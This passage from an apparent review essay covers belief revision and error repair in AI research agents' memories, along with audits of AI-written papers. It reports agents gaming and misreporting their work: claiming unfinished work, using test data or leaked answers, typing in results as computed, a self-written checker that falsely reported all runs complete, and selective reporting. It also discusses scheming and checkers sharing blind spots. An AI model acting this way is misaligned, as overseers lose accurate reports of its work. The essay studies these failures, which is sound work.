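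In the running example, c1 ("M beats the baseline") follows either from p1 and p2 together or from p3 alone. If the store records only p3 as the certificate for c1, the researcher doesn't need to recheck c1 when p1 fails. It rechecks only c2, which depends on both c1 and p1, and then c3. If the store had recorded p1 and p2 instead, the researcher would also recheck c1 unnecessarily, but it would find p3 and keep c1.

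A certificate doesn't have to describe how the agent reached its answer. This makes it useful for language models, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. In the launch example, the recording model linked the stored "no" to the two facts that favoured "no". One of these was the false fact, so correcting it led the program to the agent's mistake.

#### Where the savings come from

When the agents repaired their memories during the episodes, following every link took an average of 10.8 re-derivations per episode, compared with 6.0 for following only the model's links and 4.6 or 4.7 for following a smallest possible certificate. Accuracy was almost the same with all three. The model failed to record a certificate for only 5 of more than 4,100 correctly computed answers, and those omissions left no stale conclusions unrepaired.

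The savings depend on conclusions having redundant support. A sum depends on every number in it, so its certificate usually has to include them all. On the public benchmark, where each lookup needed the one before it, 94–100% of the affected intermediate answers changed after an update, so there were few unnecessary repairs to avoid. Research contains both patterns, since several experiments may support one claim while a long derivation needs every step.

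Recording the links also used far more tokens than it saved. The main recording model used about 100,000 tokens per episode, and the shorter repairs saved roughly 2,100 to 2,500. Recording links could still be worthwhile for an automated researcher, because re-deriving a conclusion might mean repeating a training run.

The third condition of the theorem is the hardest to meet in practice. The agent can leave out the link from p3 to c1 only if it will find p3 again when it has to reconsider c1. When Chae and colleagues hid each required entry from the agent with a probability of 25%, the agent still gave about 1.5 to 1.8 wrong final answers per episode, even with complete links. Every question in the simulation had a yes-or-no answer that the facts determined, so the experiment tested corrections of false premises but not the contraction that follows when a laboratory loses its data and leaves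 a question open.

### Whether to withdraw every descendant

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious program. When an entry fails, the program immediately withdraws the entry and all its descendants, then tries to build replacements from what remains. The agent can use a replacement only if that replacement and any others it relies on have passed a set of tests.

The program also decides which replacements are worth building. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if it rebuilds conclusion *i* and 0 if not, *wᵢ* the conclusion's value, and *cᵢ* the cost of rebuilding it. The program maximises

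Σ *wᵢxᵢ* − λ Σ *cᵢxᵢ*,

where λ determines how much cost matters. It may choose a conclusion only if it also chooses every other conclusion needed to rebuild it. A standard algorithm for cutting a network in two at the lowest cost finds the best choice exactly.

Suppose p1 fails in the running example, each conclusion is worth 1, and λ is 0.3, the value that Zhao and colleagues used. Rebuilding c1 from p3 takes almost no work. Rebuilding c2 on a clean benchmark takes 5 units of work, so c2 scores 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 and isn't worth rebuilding on its own. But c3 depends on c2 and would take only 1 more unit, so it scores 0.7. Together they score 0.2, so the program rebuilds both.

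Zhao and colleagues compared their program, MemoRepair, with six existing memory systems after deleting, correcting or replacing source entries. The existing systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, though its design guarantees this when the links between entries are complete. It produced 91–94% as many valid replacements as a program that tried to rebuild everything, using 57–76% of the resources. Even that program produced valid replacements for only 5.5–48.8% of the candidates, so most of the withdrawn entries were not replaced.

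One part of the test involved a skill trained into a model's weights. Repairing only the memory store barely reduced the model's tendency to reproduce the invalid material. Repairing only the weights left 83.4% of later actions relying on invalid information. Repairing both eliminated those actions and suppressed most of the invalid material in the weights. A system that trains on its own conclusions would therefore need both repairs.

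#### Keeping conclusions with other support

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to preserve more of the agent's work. Given a failed task and a list of faulty memories, their program traces everything that depended on those memories, including plans, tool calls and answers. It keeps any claim or plan that also cites an unaffected source. It then deletes the faulty memories and reruns only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

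The team planted faults in 150 shopping, travel and customer-service tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The program corrected the final answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which asked a language model to judge what needed repair. But when the team repeated the last request using the repaired memory, the failure returned in 26.6% of the cases the program had corrected, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent's memory has been repaired. Rerunning every step that could be rerun reduced the 26.6% to 7.1%, but it took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

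The experiment shows less about stored conclusions. Of the 143 derived memories that the program considered removing, it classified 141 as still supported and quarantined none. Its test for support is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough even if that source supports only part of a claim. After p1 fails, the program would keep c1, which is right because p3 still supports it. But it would also keep c1 if there had never been a replication, because p2 is unaffected, even though a correct scoring script alone does not show that M beats the baseline.

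#### The policies in one simulation

Chae and colleagues tested each program's central rule in their own simulation. They had to adapt the rules, so the results don't measure how well the complete programs work. The table gives averages per episode, with the GPT-5.6-luna figure first where the two agents differed.

| Repair policy | Re-derivations | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
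| Withdraw every descendant and re-derive nothing | 0 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Keep any conclusion with one unaffected ground | 0 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Re-derive every descendant | 10.8 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Re-derive direct dependents, and continue only where an answer changes | 6.8 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Re-derive whatever the model's links reach | 6.0 | 0.05 / 0.00 |

Withdrawing every descendant without re-deriving any led to more wrong answers than doing nothing, though the difference is within the margin of error. An increase would make sense, since most of the withdrawn conclusions had been right. When all conclusions had equal value, MemoRepair's selection rule selected all 2,659 candidates for rebuilding, so it did the same work as re-deriving every descendant.

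The lenient support rule repaired nothing, because each question depended on several facts and correcting one always left another unaffected. The rule failed partly because Wang and colleagues designed it for claims with separate pieces of evidence, while most of the simulated questions needed a combination of facts.

The teams also measure success differently. Zhao and colleagues count every descendant left in service as a leak. In Chae and colleagues' simulation, repairs using the model's links reached 97–100% of the stale descendants but left 44–45% of all descendants in service, which would count as leaks by that standard. Counting leaks this way makes sense if acting on a single stale conclusion would be very harmful, or if nobody can tell which descendants are safe, but it makes less sense when withdrawing a sound conclusion halts several projects.

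An automated researcher could combine the two approaches by marking every descendant of p1 as provisional straight away, re-deriving the conclusions that rest directly on p1, and continuing only where an answer changes. In the simulation, this policy needed about a third fewer re-derivations than repairing everything. It requires complete links, because the program must find every direct dependent of a changed answer.

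### Marking a conclusion instead of removing it

Two other systems keep doubtful conclusions but change how the agent finds or uses them. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each memory entry one of four states. Wang also led the work on rollback repair.

| State | When an entry has it | Rank in searches about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing it depends on has changed | Raised |
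| Needs verification | It was supported by an entry that has changed | Raised slightly |
| Historical only | It used a conclusion that is now in doubt | Lowered |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | Lowered most |

When new evidence arrives, a language model identifies the entries that the evidence replaces, and PACMI marks them as superseded. PACMI then follows the links from those entries. An entry at the end of a "supports" link needs verification, and one at the end of a "used by" link becomes historical only. If several links lead to the same entry, it gets whichever state is lowest in the table. Suppose an agent learns that a hotel has sold out. Its earlier note about the hotel becomes superseded, a claim based on that note needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only. All the text stays in the store, so the agent can still answer questions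 about what it used to believe.

The team tested PACMI on 100 cases, asking three questions in each: one about the present, one about the past, and one containing an outdated assumption. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 questions, and the best competing method made 29. Without propagation along the links, PACMI made 11 errors. The two versions of PACMI never failed on the same question, so they differed on 14, and the version with propagation was right on 11 of those. If propagation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5.7% of the time. This just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

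Repairing dependent conclusions might have helped more with larger memory stores. Each case had only six old entries and one new one. The answering model usually saw five of the seven and saw the new evidence 98.7% of the time, so it could often work out the consequences itself. Checking questions for outdated assumptions helped much more. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions rose from 3 to 50.

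The experimenters supplied the dependency links by hand, and every case had the same chain of two links. No dependent entry in the test should have stayed active, so the test could not detect whether PACMI marks entries for verification too readily. Its rule ignores other support, so after p1 fails, it would mark c1 as needing verification even though the replication still supports c1. This mistake is fairly mild because the agent could still use c1.

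#### A graph memory with AGM postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a store that keeps every version of a belief and marks the current one with a movable tag. To revise a belief, Kumiho adds a version and moves the tag. To give up a belief without replacing it (contraction), Kumiho removes the tag or hides the entry from ordinary searches.

Park claims that these operations satisfy belief-base versions of the AGM postulates of Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. Park also claims that they satisfy Hansson's postulate of Relevance and a similar one called Core-Retainment, but rejects Recovery and leaves open whether they satisfy the two supplementary AGM postulates. The program passed all 49 automated scenarios that Park wrote to test the claimed postulates.

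These claims are weaker than they appear. Park treats basic beliefs as logically independent, so no two can contradict each other. If the researcher stored "M helps at every model size" and "M harms small models" under separate names, they would be consistent in the formal model. Contraction also removes only explicitly stored beliefs. If the store contains only B and "if B then A", contracting by A changes nothing, and A still follows.

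The argument for Relevance also has a gap. Relevance forbids dropping a belief that could not help to imply the one being given up. Suppose one entry states both that M beats the baseline and that M uses less memory. Giving up the first claim removes the tag from the whole entry, so the second claim is lost too, even though it could not help to imply the first. Park acknowledges that restoring the second claim would not restore the first, but counts the second as relevant because the two shared an entry. Storing one belief per entry, which Kumiho allows, would avoid the problem.

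Kumiho can find dependent conclusions, but it leaves the agent to decide whether to change them. In Park's example, an earlier choice of an earth-tone palette depended on a user's preference for warm colours, and the user now prefers cool ones. A search along the links finds the palette decision so that the agent can review it. The same search could find c2 and c3 after p1 fails, but both would remain current until the agent acted. Chao and colleagues' tests give some reason to worry about this step, since the models they tested often recognized outdated memories but still failed to act on the change.

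### Getting the links from ordinary text

All these methods depend on the links, and most of the tests provided them. Wang and colleagues' rollback program relies on software that logs which memories and observations each step cites, and they leave it to others to infer missing links from ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues assume that the record is complete, then measure what happens when it isn't. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use. With 5% missing, 61.8% did. This is about what one would expect if finding each entry required an unbroken chain of 19 links, since the chance of all 19 being present would be about 0.83 (0.99¹⁹) in the first case and 0.38 (0.95¹⁹) in the second. A long line of research that builds on itself could be just as vulnerable to missing links.

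In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model build the record from a conversation. The model labels each utterance with one or more of eight operations, such as observing something, proposing a hypothesis, or undermining or revising a claim. It also identifies the claims involved. An ordinary program then updates a map of what each claim rests on and whether it still stands.

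A new statement counts as grounded only if everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, is still accepted. When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links backward and lists every claim that depended on it. Each alternative line of support needs its own record, so the researcher would store "M beats the baseline" twice, once with the benchmark as its grounds and once with the replication. Martins and Shapiro's system similarly keeps derivations separate.

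The team tested five models on long lists of facts in which later entries replaced 35–40% of the facts. The models answered 46–95% of simple questions correctly with an ordinary search of the list and 94–98% with the map. On questions that required several lookups, the map raised accuracy from 4–13% to 64–74%. The main results used updates that the benchmark supplied in a structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract the updates from the text instead, accuracy differed by at most 1.5 percentage points for the three models tested.

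Following the links was the easy part. Given correct links, the program found exactly the right set of dependent steps in all 64 test scenarios, while a search that stopped after one link did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read the relevant chain without the program.

Messier conversations were harder to label. In a 13-turn discussion the team wrote, where three engineers debug a system failure, Claude Sonnet 4 chose exactly the right operations for 63% of the turns and GPT-4o for 52%, even with definitions and a summary of the current map. Newer models would probably do better. On a separate set of long, open-ended conversations, the map raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 on questions where someone had later revised a premise, but did not help on the others.

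Chae and colleagues' recording model also did well on the public benchmark. It found 88–96% of the true links, and 97–100% of the links it recorded were right. Repairs based on the recorded links were almost as accurate as repairs based on perfect links. But each benchmark answer came from a short chain of plain facts, and in the simulation the model could read the exact rule behind each conclusion.

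Research notes seldom contain such a rule. There is no agreed list of premises for concluding from two model sizes that "M's gain grows with model size", and the notes don't specify which premises would be enough. A model that reads the notes might record plausible grounds that are not a certificate. None of these studies tested links extracted from free-form research material, such as laboratory notes, analysis code and draft papers, so their high repair rates may not carry over to it.

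Chae and colleagues used a simulation to test how missing and false links affect repair. When they removed 10% of the true links, repair reached only 85% of the stale conclusions, and when they removed 25%, it reached about 60%. When they added false links until these made up a third of the record, repair still reached every stale conclusion, but the number of re-derivations rose from 10 to 18 per episode. A model that is unsure whether a conclusion depends on a premise should therefore usually record the link, unless rechecking the conclusion would require an expensive experiment.

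A research agent can record some links without interpreting any text by logging which files and entries it read before it wrote each conclusion. Many of these links would be irrelevant, and the log would miss any unwritten premise.

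## Errors that no contradiction reveals

Every method of revision needs a signal to start, such as a contradiction, a withdrawn premise or a corrected entry. If the hypothetical researcher's scoring script has a bug that nobody notices, premise p2 is false, but the stored conclusions may still all agree with one another. Audits of AI-written papers suggest that automated research often contains such errors.

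### Audits of AI-written papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups with the original papers, code and data, the full list of conditions, and no time limit. A grading agent running GPT-6 Astra compared each submitted paper with its code and logs four times. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, which is whether a paper truthfully describes the work behind it.

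| Integrity problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| The agent typed in a result and presented it as computed | 2 |

A submission could have several problems, but breaking one condition was enough to fail. If Lee and colleagues had passed every paper that met at least 90% of the integrity conditions, 104 would still have failed. The total also depends on the grader. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the same instructions. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same 30. Nobody has established which grader was more accurate, so the 114 failures can't be taken as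 an exact count of bad papers.

Few of the papers seem to contain invented data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say typical faults include reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, or ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. They also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 that lacked proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. One paper credited its new method with the baseline's score.

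A misplaced number like this may not contradict anything. If the researcher had copied the wrong score for method M, conclusion c1 ("M beats the baseline") would still cite a number that appears in the files, and a program that searched for it would find it. In the hand-checked samples, such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

### Flaws in how a system chooses its results

A paper can also mislead when all its numbers are right. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four flaws. They invented a task that neither system could have memorised, in which a program must work out the hidden rule that decides which strings of coloured shapes are acceptable.

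| Possible flaw | How the team tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names, with the best previous score for each, and asked for four | Both systems tended to pick datasets with high previous scores or the first few on the list |
| Training on test data | Flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70% | Neither system peeked, but both sometimes made up their own data or used only part of what they had, without reporting it |
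| Misusing measures of success | Set a task that several measures suited | The team found no deliberate misuse, but the order of the list affected the choice, and the systems sometimes replaced the measure the user had specified |
| Selecting results afterwards | Examined how each system decides which experiments to report | Both favoured experiments with good test results, even when training or validation results were weak |

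Selecting results afterwards is the hardest of these to notice from a finished paper. Suppose M has no effect, and each experiment has a 5% chance of making it look useful. The chance that at least one of 20 experiments makes M look useful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reports only that experiment contains no false numbers, and nothing in it conflicts with the rest of the store.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether a piece of research had one of these flaws. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives 53.7% and 81.5% for this audit, probably from a later version. Some of the flaws were planted, so these figures measure how well an auditor can detect flaws, not how common they are. The two systems are also old by now.

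Seeing the underlying work has helped reviewers elsewhere too. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a test called ResearchArena. Automated reviewers that read only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also examined the code and data showed that these scores were too high.

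### Whether errors pass from one agent to another

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) lists the compounding of systematic errors in closed research loops among the main concerns about AI-driven science. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint of November 2026, describes an experiment that might have measured this compounding. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The results summarised in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) include no measure of how often an error in one study led to an error in another. Chains of citations were no deeper than expected by chance, so there may have been few long chains along which an error could travel.

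The experiment produced mistakes that could easily spread. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. An agent that stored such a claim as a premise would be treating a lack of support for an effect as a refutation of it. Some agents also plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as evidence of a "collapse" of self-improvement.

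### Correlated errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that undetected errors are especially dangerous when somebody combines many results. The paper considers research on whether the next AI system is safe to deploy, and assumes that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. The uncertainties in the results have common causes, because the agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Anyone who combines the results as if they were independent will be overconfident, even if every paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

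Their example is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that the new system is not *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and the evidence in each paper is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and all ten papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is still about 5%.

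The same problem affects checking. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, all three miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all miss the same errors, that figure is 20%. Now suppose each checker still misses 20%, but half of those are errors that none of the three can detect, and they miss the rest independently. Together they miss slightly more than 10%, and adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring that below 10%.

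Correlated errors also make contradictions less likely. Two projects with unrelated mistakes about M will probably produce different answers, and the researcher may notice the conflict. If both use the same faulty scoring script, they may produce the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without measuring any correlations, but some evidence supports their premises. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing runs from the launch script's list. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Maier also reports that many agents in the 35 laboratories shared blind spots because they ran on the same families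 of models.

None of this shows that AI errors are more correlated than human ones, which is a further claim Bowkis and colleagues make. Copies of one model clearly have more in common than two scientists do, but scientists in one field learn the same methods and can make the same mistakes for decades. The argument is strongest for safety research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later work tends to expose mistakes in most fields, whereas a wrong safety assessment might come to light only after someone had deployed a dangerous system. A wrong claim about M's accuracy would be easier to correct if somebody used M and measured the result.

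### Checkers built differently from the author

The obvious remedy is a checker that is unlikely to share the author's mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that doesn't use a language model. For each number in a paper, the program looks for the same value in the agent's result files and compares the words around each occurrence. It also tries slightly altered values to see whether the match could be a coincidence. The team then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching entries for each number and asked it to judge whether the number had the right source.

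Their published counts can be used to check how often the two methods missed the same errors. Of 129 numbers that the team had not used for tuning, 35 lacked proper support. The program wrongly accepted 6 of these and the language model 11. If their mistakes were independent, one would expect about 6 × 11 / 35, or 1.9, to be accepted by both. There was one number that both accepted. The sample is small, and the model saw only the entries that the program had selected, but this low overlap is what one would hope for from two very different checkers.

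However, many sound numbers also failed the check. The two methods agreed on only 51 of the 94 properly supported numbers. The program failed to certify 72 of the 129 numbers, and 43 of those 72 were sound. A failed check of this kind is a reason to look again, and perhaps to treat the conclusion as provisional, but not to believe the opposite.

A second model that reads only the finished text is a weaker check. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, summarises an account of a protein design competition in which one team assigned reviewing to a separate agent. This helped, but it did not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions. Maier reports that in the agents' own journal, referees that saw only the text spotted the problem in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but made the same complaint about 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation.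 An independent checker should therefore get the code and raw data, and ideally write its own analysis before it sees the author's.

### Re-deriving old results at random

An AI reasoner can also look for errors before it has reason to suspect any. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 stored conclusions are wrong, and it re-derives 60 chosen at random. If re-deriving a wrong conclusion always exposes the error, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. If it exposes the error only 80% of the time, the chance is about 91%.

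The researcher should recheck a random sample of its conclusions, because the results that people choose to recheck are rarely typical. If 60 random checks find no errors, and the checks are reliable, the researcher can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of its conclusions are wrong.

Random checks are better at revealing a problem than at removing it. On average, 60 perfect checks would find only three of the 50 errors. The researcher would then have to find out what caused them. If one came from a bug in the scoring script, the researcher could recheck everything else that used the script, as long as it had recorded which conclusions did. It should also check conclusions that many others depend on more often, since an error there does more damage.

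How the researcher re-derives a result matters as much as how many results it re-derives. Maier describes audits in which agents recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This rules out copying mistakes, but if the original run used leaked test questions, the saved files already contain the inflated scores. To test c1 properly, the researcher would need a new benchmark, or at least a separately written script and a fresh run.

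### Probabilities in place of flat conclusions

Another proposal is to store how confident the agent is in each conclusion, along with the alternatives. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, start from an agent that finds an online service unresponsive several times and stores "the service has failed". It then avoids the service and never discovers that the trouble was temporary. Their program, BeliefMem, would also store "the service is limiting requests", with a separate number for each explanation. When new evidence supports a conclusion, the program updates its number *p* by a rule called noisy-OR:

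new *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ)

Here Δ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence, and the program caps *p* at 0.99. For example, if *p* = 0.7 and Δ = 0.5, the new value is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

An agent with BeliefMem succeeded on about 60% of simulated household tasks, compared with 54% for the best existing memory system tested. When the team planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored flat conclusions. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents did better when they represented what they didn't know as well as what they had observed.

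Research is a harder test because noisy-OR treats every new piece of evidence as independent. Suppose the researcher stores c1 at 0.7 and then receives three more supporting reports, each with strength 0.7. The value rises to 1 − 0.3⁴, or 0.992, which the program caps at 0.99. The result would be the same if all four reports came from one faulty script. Correlated errors therefore make the stored number more misleading, and the researcher is unlikely to recheck a wrong conclusion stored at 0.99.

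The program also weights recent evidence heavily. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25 no matter how well supported it was, while a new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9. So one bad training run could reverse the researcher's view of M, much as it could under the AGM postulate of Success. Liao and colleagues describe the stored values as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten such conclusions are true.

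Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, found that the benefit of such memory depends on knowing how reliable each source is. On three ordinary conversations, updating probabilities by Bayes' rule did no better than keeping the latest value. On a test with contradictory and outdated statements, it scored 100 against 67 once the program had an estimate of each statement's reliability. But estimating reliability from the wording was easy to exploit, and a confidently phrased falsehood received a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped the trust in each statement at the trust in its source.

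This limit works only if the program can trace a claim to its source through any notes that repeated it, which Singh's program does not yet do. A program that uses probabilities therefore needs to record its justifications too. With that record, the researcher could count four reports from the same script as one piece of evidence. It could also use the probabilities to choose which conclusions to re-derive, though it should still pick some at random in case the probabilities are wrong.

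### Machine-checked proof and the claim it supports

Machine-checked proof is the strongest barrier against hidden errors. In a language such as Lean, a small, fixed program checks every step, and neither the author's blind spots nor persuasive writing affects the result. Such a check would presumably have caught the sign error behind OpenAI's withdrawals. Mathematicians can even rely on a proof that nobody yet understands. Torres reports that Levent Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis exists only in Lean, and that three mathematicians have proposed a public project to turn it into a proof that people can read.

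The checker establishes that the formal statement is true, but not that it means the same as the sentence in the paper. Torres describes such a gap in OpenAI's preprint of 24 November 2026 on multiplying square tables of numbers. The number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables grows roughly as *n* to some power. That power is 3 for the schoolbook method, and the preprint puts the best possible power at exactly 9/4. The preprint's theorem covers methods that may add, multiply and divide, but the Lean version covers only methods that never divide.

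This matters for only half of the theorem. A fast method that doesn't use division is still fast when division is allowed, so that half still holds. But proving that no faster method exists without division doesn't exclude a faster one that uses it. Mathematicians may well be able to extend the proof to methods that use division, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, in most number systems, divisions can be removed from such calculations with little extra computation. That step would still be outside the part that Lean checked.

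A reasoner can handle this by storing two entries. The formal statement is a derived conclusion with a strong justification, and "the formal statement means what the paper claims" is a premise that somebody has to check by reading. Checking this premise is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands. But the definitions those lines rely on need checking too, and an agent that writes both the paper and the formal statement could misunderstand the problem in the same way in both.

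Proof helps less with experiments. Given a precise rule for when one method beats another, Lean could confirm that c1 follows from p1, p2 and the recorded scores, but not that benchmark D contains no training data. The result would be conditional, like the theorems that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the researcher would still have to find out whether the conditions hold.

### Whether more capable models will find the errors

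One reply is that better models will find the mistakes that earlier ones left behind, and there is good evidence that they can. Maier reports that in the agents' journal, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that the code didn't support the claims in any of them. One program, for example, looked up the answer key. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew it. The submission's accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it. This is the fault that would make p1 false, and no contradiction had revealed it.

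Newer models also seem to leave fewer errors. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 6. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, which might have favoured it. But when Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the sample of 30, it too ranked OpenAI's agents well above the others.

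Progress has not been steady, however. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity conditions, compared with 65.3% for Opus 4.8. A model that writes more honest papers may also still be a poor checker. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the sources of numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. It had the relevant entries, so missing evidence doesn't fully explain the failure.

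Bowkis and colleagues give a reason the remaining errors may get harder to find. If developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Better reviewers would help, but if developers train them the same way as the agents, both may improve together and still miss the same errors.

The number of undetected errors also depends on how much research agents produce. If checking improves so that 5% of errors escape instead of 20%, but agents produce ten times as much work with the same error rate, there will be 2.5 times as many undetected errors. A newer model could recheck the old work, and this may become routine as checking gets easier. If it finds an error, the researcher will still need the recorded justifications to work out which later conclusions depended on that error.
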